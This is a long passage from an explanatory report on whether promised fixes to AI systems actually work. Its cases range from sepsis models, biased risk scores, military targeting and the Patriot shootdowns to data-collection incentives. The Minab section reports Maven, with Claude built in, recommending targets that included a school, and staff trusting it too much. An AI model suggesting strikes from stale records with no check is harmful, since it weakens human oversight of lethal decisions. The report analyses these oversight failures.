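The comparison by Wong and colleagues is the strongest evidence of a real improvement, because both versions scored the same patients and the new one did better at all four sites.

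It doesn't show that local data was responsible, though. All four sites had retrained the model, so the researchers couldn't tell how it would have done without retraining. The Tufts result suggests that the changes Epic made for everyone may account for much of the gain. The standard version did about as well there as the retrained ones did elsewhere, although Tufts has different patients. A hospital could settle the question by running the standard and retrained versions side by side.

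The new model's alerts may also have affected the diagnoses used to judge its accuracy. Doctors at the four sites saw the alerts, and an alert may lead a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that help define a sepsis case. A false alarm could then be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. The other two evaluations avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff.

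### Did the alerts come before doctors suspected sepsis?

Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected). The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of those orders, depending on the site.

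At Mass General Brigham, leaving out scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference under the Sepsis-3 definition, but leaving out those from after the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. The new model therefore gives doctors some warning they don't already have, which Kamran and colleagues did not find when they tested the old one. But part of the new model's apparent performance may still come from following doctors' suspicions.

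Some patients get no usable warning. The new model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

False alarms also remain common, though the measured rate depends on how they are counted. A per-stay analysis usually takes a patient's highest score, but staff have to deal with alerts as they arrive. When Tuttle and colleagues checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals silence a patient's alerts after an alarm to spare their staff. Doing so for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, because an early false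 alarm could silence a later correct one.

An improved model helps only where hospitals install it. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version in August 2025, nearly three years after its release. More than 100 organisations still used the original. Each organisation decides when to switch. According to Vaidya, Epic responded to the meta-analysis by saying that most of the included studies covered first-generation models, and it pointed to the four-site evaluation. This response is a reasonable defence of the new model, but it doesn't justify leaving the old one in use.

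### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

In a second well-known case, the repair did not require data from new patients. American hospitals and insurers used an algorithm from Optum, a health services company, to choose chronically ill people for extra care, such as help from specially trained nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of almost 50,000 patients. Among patients rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

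The algorithm's designers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) reports that Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Likely reasons include poorer access to care and distrust of doctors.

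More records with the same target would have made the algorithm better at predicting cost. With unlimited data, a model trained to minimise squared error approaches

f(x) = E[cost | x]

the average cost for patients whose records look like x. Suppose one group of patients costs $8,000 a year on average and an equally ill group costs $6,200 because its members see doctors less often. A model that predicts both figures exactly has no error left for more data to remove, and it still ranks the second group as less in need of help. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, but past spending and treatment reflected the same difference in access.

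Obermeyer and colleagues trained models on the same patients with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Working with Optum, they then tried a target that combined health and cost. They measured bias by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score. In Optum's national data, this excess fell 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758.

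The 84% comes from a test on existing records, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of the repaired algorithm in use. In October 2019 New York's regulators told UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, to either show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it, according to Government Technology. The following month Optum still hadn't said whether it would adopt the researchers' changes, according to the blog Awesome Capital (2019). Optum had reproduced the finding but called the conclusion misleading, because doctors were supposed to consider other information as well as the score. A follow-up could have measured whether doctors did this well enough to correct the bias.

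The new target may also have some of the old problem. Chronic conditions enter the records only after diagnosis, so people who seldom see a doctor may still look healthier than they are.

### Does adding hospitals cure X-ray shortcuts?

X-ray models that rely on signs of which hospital an image came from are predicting the right target from a misleading cue, or shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied about 158,000 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, in New York, showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A model could tell which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, using signs such as the markers technicians place in the picture.

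Recognising the hospital was therefore a good way to guess the diagnosis. On X-rays from both hospitals, ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.86. A model trained on both reached 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University. Adding the second hospital's data gave the model a shortcut it couldn't have learned from either hospital alone.

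The researchers then selected training X-rays to vary the pneumonia rate at each hospital. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on X-rays from the two training hospitals. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, it did better on X-rays from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. A maker that promises data from more hospitals therefore also needs to say how common the disease is in each hospital's images.

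Models for detecting COVID-19 had the same weakness. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined models whose developers had often collected X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. The models relied partly on shortcuts, including text markers and the position of patients' shoulders, and did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. The researchers also warned that testing a model at a new hospital can miss a shortcut if the same cue works there. For example, if most hospitals use portable scanners for their sickest patients, a model that recognises portable scanners will seem to work at most of them.

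In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding data from a second hospital helps. They trained models for nine diagnoses on combinations of four public X-ray collections, and measured each model's accuracy on the group of patients for whom it did worst. In 43% of the combinations, a model trained on data from two hospitals did worse on this measure than one trained on data from a single hospital, even when tested on patients from both. In the other 57%, the added data did not reduce this accuracy, so collecting data from more hospitals is still often worth trying, though it does not guarantee an improvement.

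### What recalls of AI medical devices reveal

Studies of recalls cover many more products, but in much less detail. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI medical devices through a route called 510(k). The maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but doesn't have to test it prospectively on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls of 60 devices (6.3%). Makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors.

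About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all 510(k) devices. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. But recalls are still concentrated in the first year after allowing for this. The researchers estimated that 3.4% of devices are recalled in their first year, and another 3.1% over the next two years combined.

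Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 903 devices. Makers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The difference was less certain after the researchers adjusted for other device features. Missing information about clinical studies was then associated with a 39% higher rate of recall, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high.

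Many of these recalls had nothing to do with a model's predictions. In Ren and colleagues' sample, makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment but only 2.1% of software-only devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists faults that more training data would not fix, such as low battery life and a probe handle that might crack.

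The records are also a poor guide to whether repairs last. Lin and colleagues counted 113 recalls of 40 devices, including 27 of a single device. Those 27 may reflect separate faults rather than failed repairs, since the examples given include lost treatment information, underestimated doses and trouble correcting a patient's position. Counting recurrences would require matching each recall to the software version and to the fault that the previous version was meant to fix, which none of these studies did. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that makers hadn't labelled as recalls, so a maker could have retrained a model several times without appearing in their figures.

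There is a little evidence on regressions. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted 162 recalls by the cause on record. Software design accounted for 42%, and changes to software, manufacturing, suppliers or labels for 7%. The list of causes has no entry for training data, and makers were still investigating 23% of the recalls. Among high-risk medical devices in general, each additional approved modification per year went with a 28% higher risk of recall, according to *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*. Modifications may introduce faults, but troubled devices probably also need more of them. (A later section covers the plans under which the FDA approves future changes to a model in advance.)

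### Better predictions and better outcomes

A more accurate model helps patients only if staff act on its alerts in time and the treatment works. None of the three evaluations of Epic's new model measured whether fewer patients died. Such evidence is rare for medical AI generally. Lin and colleagues examined 691 devices, and the FDA summaries reported a randomised trial for six of them and patient outcomes for three.

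Comparing death rates before and after a hospital installs a model can mislead. Cull and colleagues (2023) found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model, but Dutta and colleagues point out that the alerts may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis a year and 20 of them die. If alerts lead it to diagnose 40 more patients with mild cases, all of whom would have recovered anyway, the death rate falls from 20% to about 14% even though the alerts saved no one.

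A randomised trial can avoid this. The model scores every patient, but staff see alerts for only a random half of those who cross the threshold. Researchers then compare deaths between the two halves, counting every flagged patient whether or not a doctor diagnosed sepsis. Staff who see alerts for some patients may become more watchful with others, so it can be better to randomise whole wards or hospitals (a cluster-randomised trial). In a stepped-wedge trial, hospitals start using the model at different times, in random order, until all of them have it. To test a repair, researchers would compare the new version with the old one instead of with no alerts.

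Such trials are large but feasible. About 10% of patients with sepsis at the four sites Wong and colleagues studied died in hospital. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in this death rate to 8%, a trial would need at least 3,200 patients with sepsis in each group, and more if it randomised whole hospitals. The four sites recorded 7,401 sepsis cases during the study.

One of those sites, MetroHealth in Cleveland, had already run a smaller trial of a sepsis warning system in its emergency department. In *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about 600 patients to usual care or to care in which the system also alerted the medical staff and a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The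 trial tested the model and the pharmacist together, so the pharmacist may have contributed as much as the model did.

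## Can outsiders check a promised fix to a military system?

Researchers could test Epic's sepsis model without Epic's help because hospitals had its scores and knew which patients had become ill. Outsiders can rarely test a weapon this way. Armed forces keep test results secret, partly with good reason, since an enemy who learned that a system missed vehicles in snow would attack in snow. Real engagements are also rare, so even the military may have little experience to judge a fix by. Opponents change their weapons and tactics, so a fix that worked may be out of date by the next war. And a government may never admit to the failure that needs fixing, such as its weapon killing the wrong people.

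### The Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft

The best-documented older case is the Patriot, an American air defence system that tracks incoming objects by radar and fires missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which attacked the battery's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

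The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, found that Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight clear successes and one probable success. Two of 11 engagements were therefore against friendly aircraft, which matches the 18% reported by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory.

The Patriot's software classified objects by comparing their flight with criteria that engineers had written. Because it was not a learned model, more training data could not have fixed it. The software mistook one aircraft for a ballistic missile and the other for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was thought to have. Engineers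 could narrow such criteria, but the system might then miss a real missile.

A second safeguard should have caught the mistake. A Patriot sends coded signals to aircraft, and friendly ones reply to identify themselves. The board found that this equipment "performed very poorly" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It had also performed poorly in many training exercises, so the military didn't need more data to discover the fault. Patriot batteries also received too little information from radar planes and ships that might have recognised the aircraft.

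The way crews used the system made these faults more dangerous. The Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust it, which made sense for a heavy missile attack. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the war, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged. The board thought Patriots might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations and only one in a million led to a launch, Patriots would still have fired at friendly aircraft twice.

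Operators had also lost some of the skills they needed to catch such errors. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), their training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and their ability to track other air traffic had declined. The British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

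The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification equipment, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. By December 2004, the Army said changes to hardware, software and tactics had improved the Patriot's performance.

There is little public evidence that these changes fixed the problem. In tests in 2004 and 2005, the Patriot intercepted several ballistic missiles at once, but it had handled ballistic missiles well in Iraq too. A relevant test would have included a few missiles among many friendly aircraft, which requires a simulator. About a decade after the shootdowns, the Pentagon's test office still reported that training didn't prepare operators for complex engagements. A few years without shootdowns would mean little unless crews had worked under similarly crowded skies.

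### What is known about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says a UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. Other counts range from 156 to at least 168. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, but the admiral commanding its forces in the region testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

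The military opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault (OPB, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Much of the public account therefore comes from unnamed officials.

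Those officials consistently say the record was outdated. According to The New York Times (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the school as a military target when it reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war. The school had been fenced off from the neighbouring base since sometime between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed a sports field and brightly painted walls.

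An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that senior officers also received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and needed rechecking. So the military had the correct information about the school and a warning about the list, but still carried out the strike.

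The role of AI is less clear. Central Command used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence and helps plan strikes. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school site among its recommended targets, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude model, which was built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That doesn't establish that Claude suggested the school, or that a different model given the same record would have left it out.

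Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked their absence partly to staff cuts. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a person made the final decision, but the Pentagon has published nothing to confirm this. Even if he is right, that person may have had little time to question the list, since Maven had cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes.

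According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the UN mission found that the school was the intended target and rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit it by accident. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Planners could still have aimed at the school because an outdated record led them to believe it was military, but the reported warnings make it harder to treat the strike as an innocent mistake.

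### Correcting a database is different from retraining a model

If the Minab error lay in the database and not in a model's training, as Santoro argues, the direct fix is to correct the school's entry, which requires no retraining. Anyone with access to the database can then check whether the entry is right.

Correcting that entry doesn't protect other schools, but auditors could estimate how many other entries are wrong. They could pick 300 targets at random and compare each with recent images. If all 300 were correct, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 1%. That limit would still be too high because, by O'Connor's account, 13,000 targets were struck in a month of the war, and 1% of those is 130. A larger audit could support a lower limit, and it wouldn't require any strikes.

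Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir also made dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets. But Maven still can't correct the military's main intelligence databases, and it isn't public whether any of the changes involved retraining a model.

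Software that flags outdated targets could catch most of them and still fail in practice. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are outdated, and the software flags nine of them along with 5% of the others. Analysts would get about 59 flags, about 50 of them false alarms. If they had to clear the list in a day, they might start to dismiss flags too quickly. They might also stop checking targets that had no flag, including the outdated one the software missed.

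Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the strike. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. A useful fix would therefore have to specify who checks a target's record and give that person time to do it.

Evaluators could test the new flags using old records of sites that have since changed use. They would give Maven each old entry and the current intelligence on the site, count how many outdated entries it flagged, and repeat the test with entries that were still correct. The developers mustn't see the test sites in advance. Larry Lewis, who founded a centre for autonomy and AI at the Center for Naval Analyses, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Testing before a strike is better still, but it can't replace checking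 what each strike hit.

### What is known about military image recognition

Retraining is a more natural fix for Maven's image recognition. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to detect objects in drone video using machine learning, and such models can fail when the scenery changes. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in snow. These figures are too old to show how accurate Maven is today, but they show how much accuracy a model can lose when the weather changes.

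An Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an even clearer case in 2021, according to Defense One. An experimental program for recognising missiles had learned from images taken at a slant. On images from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time, while its confidence was about 90%. Simpson blamed the training data. Adding overhead images might well have fixed the low accuracy, and engineers could have checked by training the model with and without them. But they would also have needed to fix the false confidence, or users would have had no warning of errors at other unfamiliar angles.

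No independent before-and-after test of a retrained Maven model appears to be public. Outsiders don't know how often the military retrains these models, or whether an update for snow makes them worse in deserts. To detect a decline like that, evaluators would have to compare the old and new versions separately for each kind of terrain, weather and sensor, because an overall accuracy figure wouldn't show it.

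### What the Pentagon requires after a change

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires new verification and testing when developers change a weapon after its initial operational tests. This includes regression tests on the software to make sure critical safety features haven't got worse. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains the requirement also applies when machine learning changes how a system operates.

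This is a sensible rule against regressions, but a weapon can keep all its safety features and still have the fault the update was meant to fix. The directive also doesn't require the Pentagon to publish the results.

Maven may fall outside these rules because officials describe it as software that informs human decisions, not as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software used to select targets and decide when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to have been published.

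The Pentagon's independent test office has much less capacity to check tests than it had two years ago. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. The Pentagon also ended all of an outside research institute's work for the office, as CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reports.

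In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But it also found that the test office's remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The armed services can test the others themselves, but they also want the weapons in the field. Software that developers update every few weeks would add to the test office's workload.

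### Could cleared evaluators check the fix?

Outside evaluators with security clearances could examine classified tests and publish a short conclusion without revealing how to defeat the weapon. The Defense Science Board's Patriot investigation shows that this can work. Its team heard from the Army, the Air Force, Central Command and Raytheon, the Patriot's maker. The full report is classified, but in the public summary the team plainly criticised the identification equipment and the reliance on automation.

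The investigation also shows the limits of such reviews. The summary came out almost two years after the shootdowns, and several members of the team worked for defence contractors. The team recommended repairs but did not return to test them.

To check a promised repair, evaluators with security clearance would need to choose their own test cases, keep them from the developer and run both the old and new versions. They could then publish which version they tested, how many cases they used and whether the system met a preset limit, while keeping secret the exact conditions in which it still failed. For a targeting database, they could publish the size of the audit and the number of outdated entries without naming any site.

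The public would still have to trust people whose access depends on the department they are inspecting. Evaluators who report to Congress would be harder for the Pentagon to ignore or dismiss, though it could still withhold records from them. Groups outside government can provide a partial check. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm in war, has published an assessment of the Minab strike with a location and a casualty count. Such records can show that schools are still being hit after a promised fix, but not how many outdated targets the military caught in time, so they can't establish on their own whether the fix reduced the error rate.

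## Why do companies and their customers favour collecting more data?

When outsiders can't check whether a repair worked, they have to rely on the company's word, so it matters what the company stands to gain. Collecting more data can benefit the company even if the repair fails. It may also suit customers who would rather wait for an improved product than give up the one they bought.

### How data can win customers

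Economists have studied the idea that a company with more customers gets more data, improves its product and so attracts still more customers. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two firms that compete on price over many periods. Firm i's product is worth

s_i + f_i(N_i)

to a customer, where s_i is its value without any customer data, N_i is the number of periods in which the firm has served customers, and f_i(N_i) is the value added by what it learned from them. The firm learns only from customers it serves. Looking ahead from today, the firm with the larger value of

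(1 − δ) Σ δᵗ [s_i + f_i(N_i + t)], for t = 0, 1, 2, …

wins the customers now and keeps them. Here δ is what a dollar received next period is worth today.

Suppose two products are equally good without data. The incumbent's data adds $10 per period for each customer, and it has nothing left to learn. The entrant's data will add nothing for three periods and $15 per period after that. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the entrant's learning is worth 0.9³ × 15, or about $10.94 per period, so the entrant wins even though it starts with no data. If it needed four periods to learn, the figure would be about $9.84 and the incumbent would win.

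To attract customers while its product is still worse, the entrant has to charge very little, perhaps less than its costs. In the model, a company therefore has a reason to release a product before it is good. In the basic version this is best for society, but the calculation includes only the firms and their customers, all of whom have perfect information. It leaves out harm to anyone else, such as a child crossing in front of a school bus.

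### When the advantage fails

More data doesn't always improve a product much. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) examines Amazon's sales forecasts. In theory, forecast errors should shrink in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√T, where N is the number of products and T is the number of periods a product has been on sale. In practice, forecasts improved with a longer sales history but hardly at all with more products. Forecasting sales is very different from recognising a closed freeway lane, but the result suggests that a company can gather a lot of data without getting the kind that reduces its errors.

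Rivals may also catch up. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, give the example of smart thermostats, which learn a household's preferences so quickly that Nest, the first company to make them, now has several strong competitors. VAAK, a Japanese start-up, used 100,000 hours of shop video to train software to spot shoplifters, but other companies can get similar video fairly easily. Data gives a lasting advantage only if it adds a lot of value and stays relevant, and if rivals can't easily find a substitute or copy the improvements.

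Driverless cars may meet these conditions better than most products. Errors fall more slowly as data accumulates, but Hagiu and Wright argue that the last small improvements can be worth the most, because they make a car safe enough to use widely. A company that believes it is close to that point has a strong reason to keep collecting data.

A company may have this incentive even if it is wrong about the value of its data. Hagiu and Wright write in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* that people usually "grossly overestimate" the advantage data gives. Executives and investors act on what they believe, so overestimating the advantage can still influence how a company responds to an accident.

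### Using the data for something else

A company can use data from one product to build another. Tesla's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to investors, says the company is applying what it has learned from self-driving to its humanoid robot, Optimus. This does not show that Tesla has ever chosen a safety repair because the data would help it build another product.

The chance to reuse data could still lead a company to choose a repair that is less likely to work. Suppose a successful repair is worth $10 million to the company. A hand-written rule has an 80% chance of working, so its expected value is $8 million. Retraining costs the same and has only a 60% chance of working, but the new data is worth another $3 million to the company's other products, even if the repair fails. Retraining therefore has an expected value of $9 million, and the company would choose it.

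Old data may be less useful in a new product than it seems, though. The founder of x.ai, which built an assistant for arranging meetings by email, told an interviewer that Google's huge store of emails and calendars contained none of the data he needed, because it had no examples of people negotiating with a software agent.

### Updates are cheaper than stopping

Once engineers have written and tested an update, sending it to 20,000 cars costs little more than sending it to 4,000, but the cost of taking cars off the road grows with the fleet. If each car earned, say, $100 a day after running costs, a two-week suspension would cost $5.6 million for 4,000 cars and $28 million for 20,000. So as a company grows, an update becomes more attractive compared with a suspension, even if it is no more likely to work.

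Cost may have influenced Waymo's refusal to suspend service near Austin's schools, but no public document shows that the company weighed lost fares against children's safety. Waymo also took its cars off freeways in May 2026 before any regulator ordered it to.

### Why buyers accept the promise

A buyer that doesn't believe a promised repair will work may have to cancel the contract, find a replacement and retrain its staff. Hagiu and Wright point out that when a product improves by learning from one customer's own data, that customer loses more by leaving. A hospital that has retrained Epic's sepsis model on its patients, for example, would have to repeat much of that work with another supplier. A credible promise of improvement can therefore persuade a buyer to keep a contract even when the product is performing badly.

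Officials who approved a purchase may also not want to admit it was a mistake. Psychologists call the tendency to keep investing in a failing choice "escalation of commitment". It is a plausible reason for accepting one more update, but hard to document because few officials would record that motive. Some buyers do give up on a product, as Plainfield and Los Angeles did with PredPol.

There is better evidence that buyers dislike remedies that make a product less useful. British police forces, for example, objected to the stricter facial recognition setting because it gave them fewer leads. They stated this operational reason openly, and it can explain why they would prefer a new model to a limit on the old one without assuming that anyone was protecting a reputation.

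### Ten billion miles

Tesla says in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a July filing for investors, that training on data from its fleet of millions of vehicles will let it "continually improve safety, rapidly scale the network and improve profitability". This is direct evidence that Tesla expects the data to serve both safety and profit, though it doesn't show which would come first if they conflicted.

In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that safe unsupervised driving would require roughly 10 billion miles of training data. According to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026), he was responding to a discussion of whether the chipmaker NVIDIA threatened Tesla's position. Tesla's customers had already driven nearly six billion miles with its software by the end of September 2025, so Musk's claim about safety also implied that a new competitor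 was years behind. Electrek reports that he had earlier said six billion miles would be enough.

Tesla passed 10 billion miles in 2026 and was adding about 29 million a day, according to Carscoops, which noted that customers still had no unsupervised version. By then, Tesla had begun offering some robotaxi rides without a supervisor in Dallas and Houston, according to its *Q1 2026 Update*. A company with a large fleet will eventually reach any mileage target, whether or not its software has become safe. At 29 million miles a day, Tesla would add another four billion in less than five months.

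Claims about miles can also attract customers directly. In one version of Hagiu and Wright's model, products keep improving while people use them, so customers want to choose the firm they expect everyone else to choose. If they all expect the incumbent to win, it can win even when its rival would offer more value. A company therefore gains from persuading people that it has an unbeatable lead in data.

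### Waymo's plan for 20,000 cars

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported on 19 October 2026 that Waymo intended to grow from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, using part of a $5 billion loan. *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026) adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The figures come from unnamed people familiar with the plan. Waymo has said only that the money will "accelerate the continued expansion" of its service, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026).

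Waymo's cars were again entering closed freeway lanes that month, and NHTSA opened its school-bus recall query less than three weeks later. In January, NHTSA had also opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, according to Claims Journal.

So Waymo was planning to expand while there were serious doubts about its repairs. The reports don't show that it wanted the extra cars for their data, since each car also earns fares. But expansion raises the standard a repair has to meet. With five times as many cars, a repair that halves the failures per car would still leave two and a half times as many failures as before.

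### Google's face scans

Collecting data to fix a known weakness can harm the people who supply it. In 2019 Google was preparing the Pixel 4, a phone that owners could unlock with their face. Facial recognition often worked less well on darker skin, so Google hired contractors through the staffing agency Randstad to scan a wide range of faces.

Former contractors told the New York Daily News that they were told to target people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta. They offered $5 gift cards. One said homeless people were targeted because they were "the least likely to say anything to the media", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019). Contractors also said they called the scan a "selfie game" and pressed people to sign consent forms without reading them.

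Google told Gizmodo that it wanted the Pixel 4's facial recognition to be fair and secure. The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* reports that Google executives gave the same reason in an email to colleagues, which a company spokesman passed to a reporter. The Next Web's *Google exploited homeless black people to develop the Pixel 4’s facial recognition* (2019) reports that Google suspended the programme after Atlanta officials demanded answers.

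Google's stated motive is believable, because a phone that fails to recognise many of its owners is both unfair and hard to sell. The missing data was a real problem, and collecting a more varied set of faces was a sensible remedy. The allegations concern how contractors got the data, and they come mostly from unnamed workers. If they are true, contractors mistreated people to get data that Google had a good reason to collect.

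### When profit and safety agree

A company with a commercial motive for promising a repair may still be telling the truth. Unsafe products can ruin a company, and Cruise's driverless taxi business never recovered from its accident. Waymo therefore has good commercial reasons to want its cars to stop for school buses.

Keeping a system out of service can also prevent its maker from learning how to improve it. In Hagiu and Wright's model, a firm without customers learns nothing. A maker could also find out much sooner whether a repair had worked with 20,000 cars on the road than with 4,000, though more people would be in danger if the repair had failed.

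The choice between deployment and learning is starker in the model than in practice. A car company can also learn with a trained driver behind the wheel, in staged tests, or by running new software without letting it control the car. These methods are slower or more expensive for some failures, and they may miss problems that appear only in ordinary service. Still, because they exist, a company asking to keep its product in full use should explain why it can't get the data it needs more safely.

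### Orders to delete data and models

Regulators can take away the benefit of collecting data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, did this to Everalbum, which made the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had turned on face recognition by default for most users and kept photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. Everalbum had combined faces from users' photos with public pictures to develop commercial facial recognition services, according to JD Supra's *FTC Settles with Everalbum Over Misuse of Facial Recognition Technology*.

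The settlement, which became final in May 2021, required Everalbum to delete the photos from closed accounts and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that the company also had to file a compliance report after a year, which the FTC said it would make public. Everalbum had already closed the app in August 2020, so the order had no current users to protect, but it did prevent the company from keeping what it had built from users' photos.

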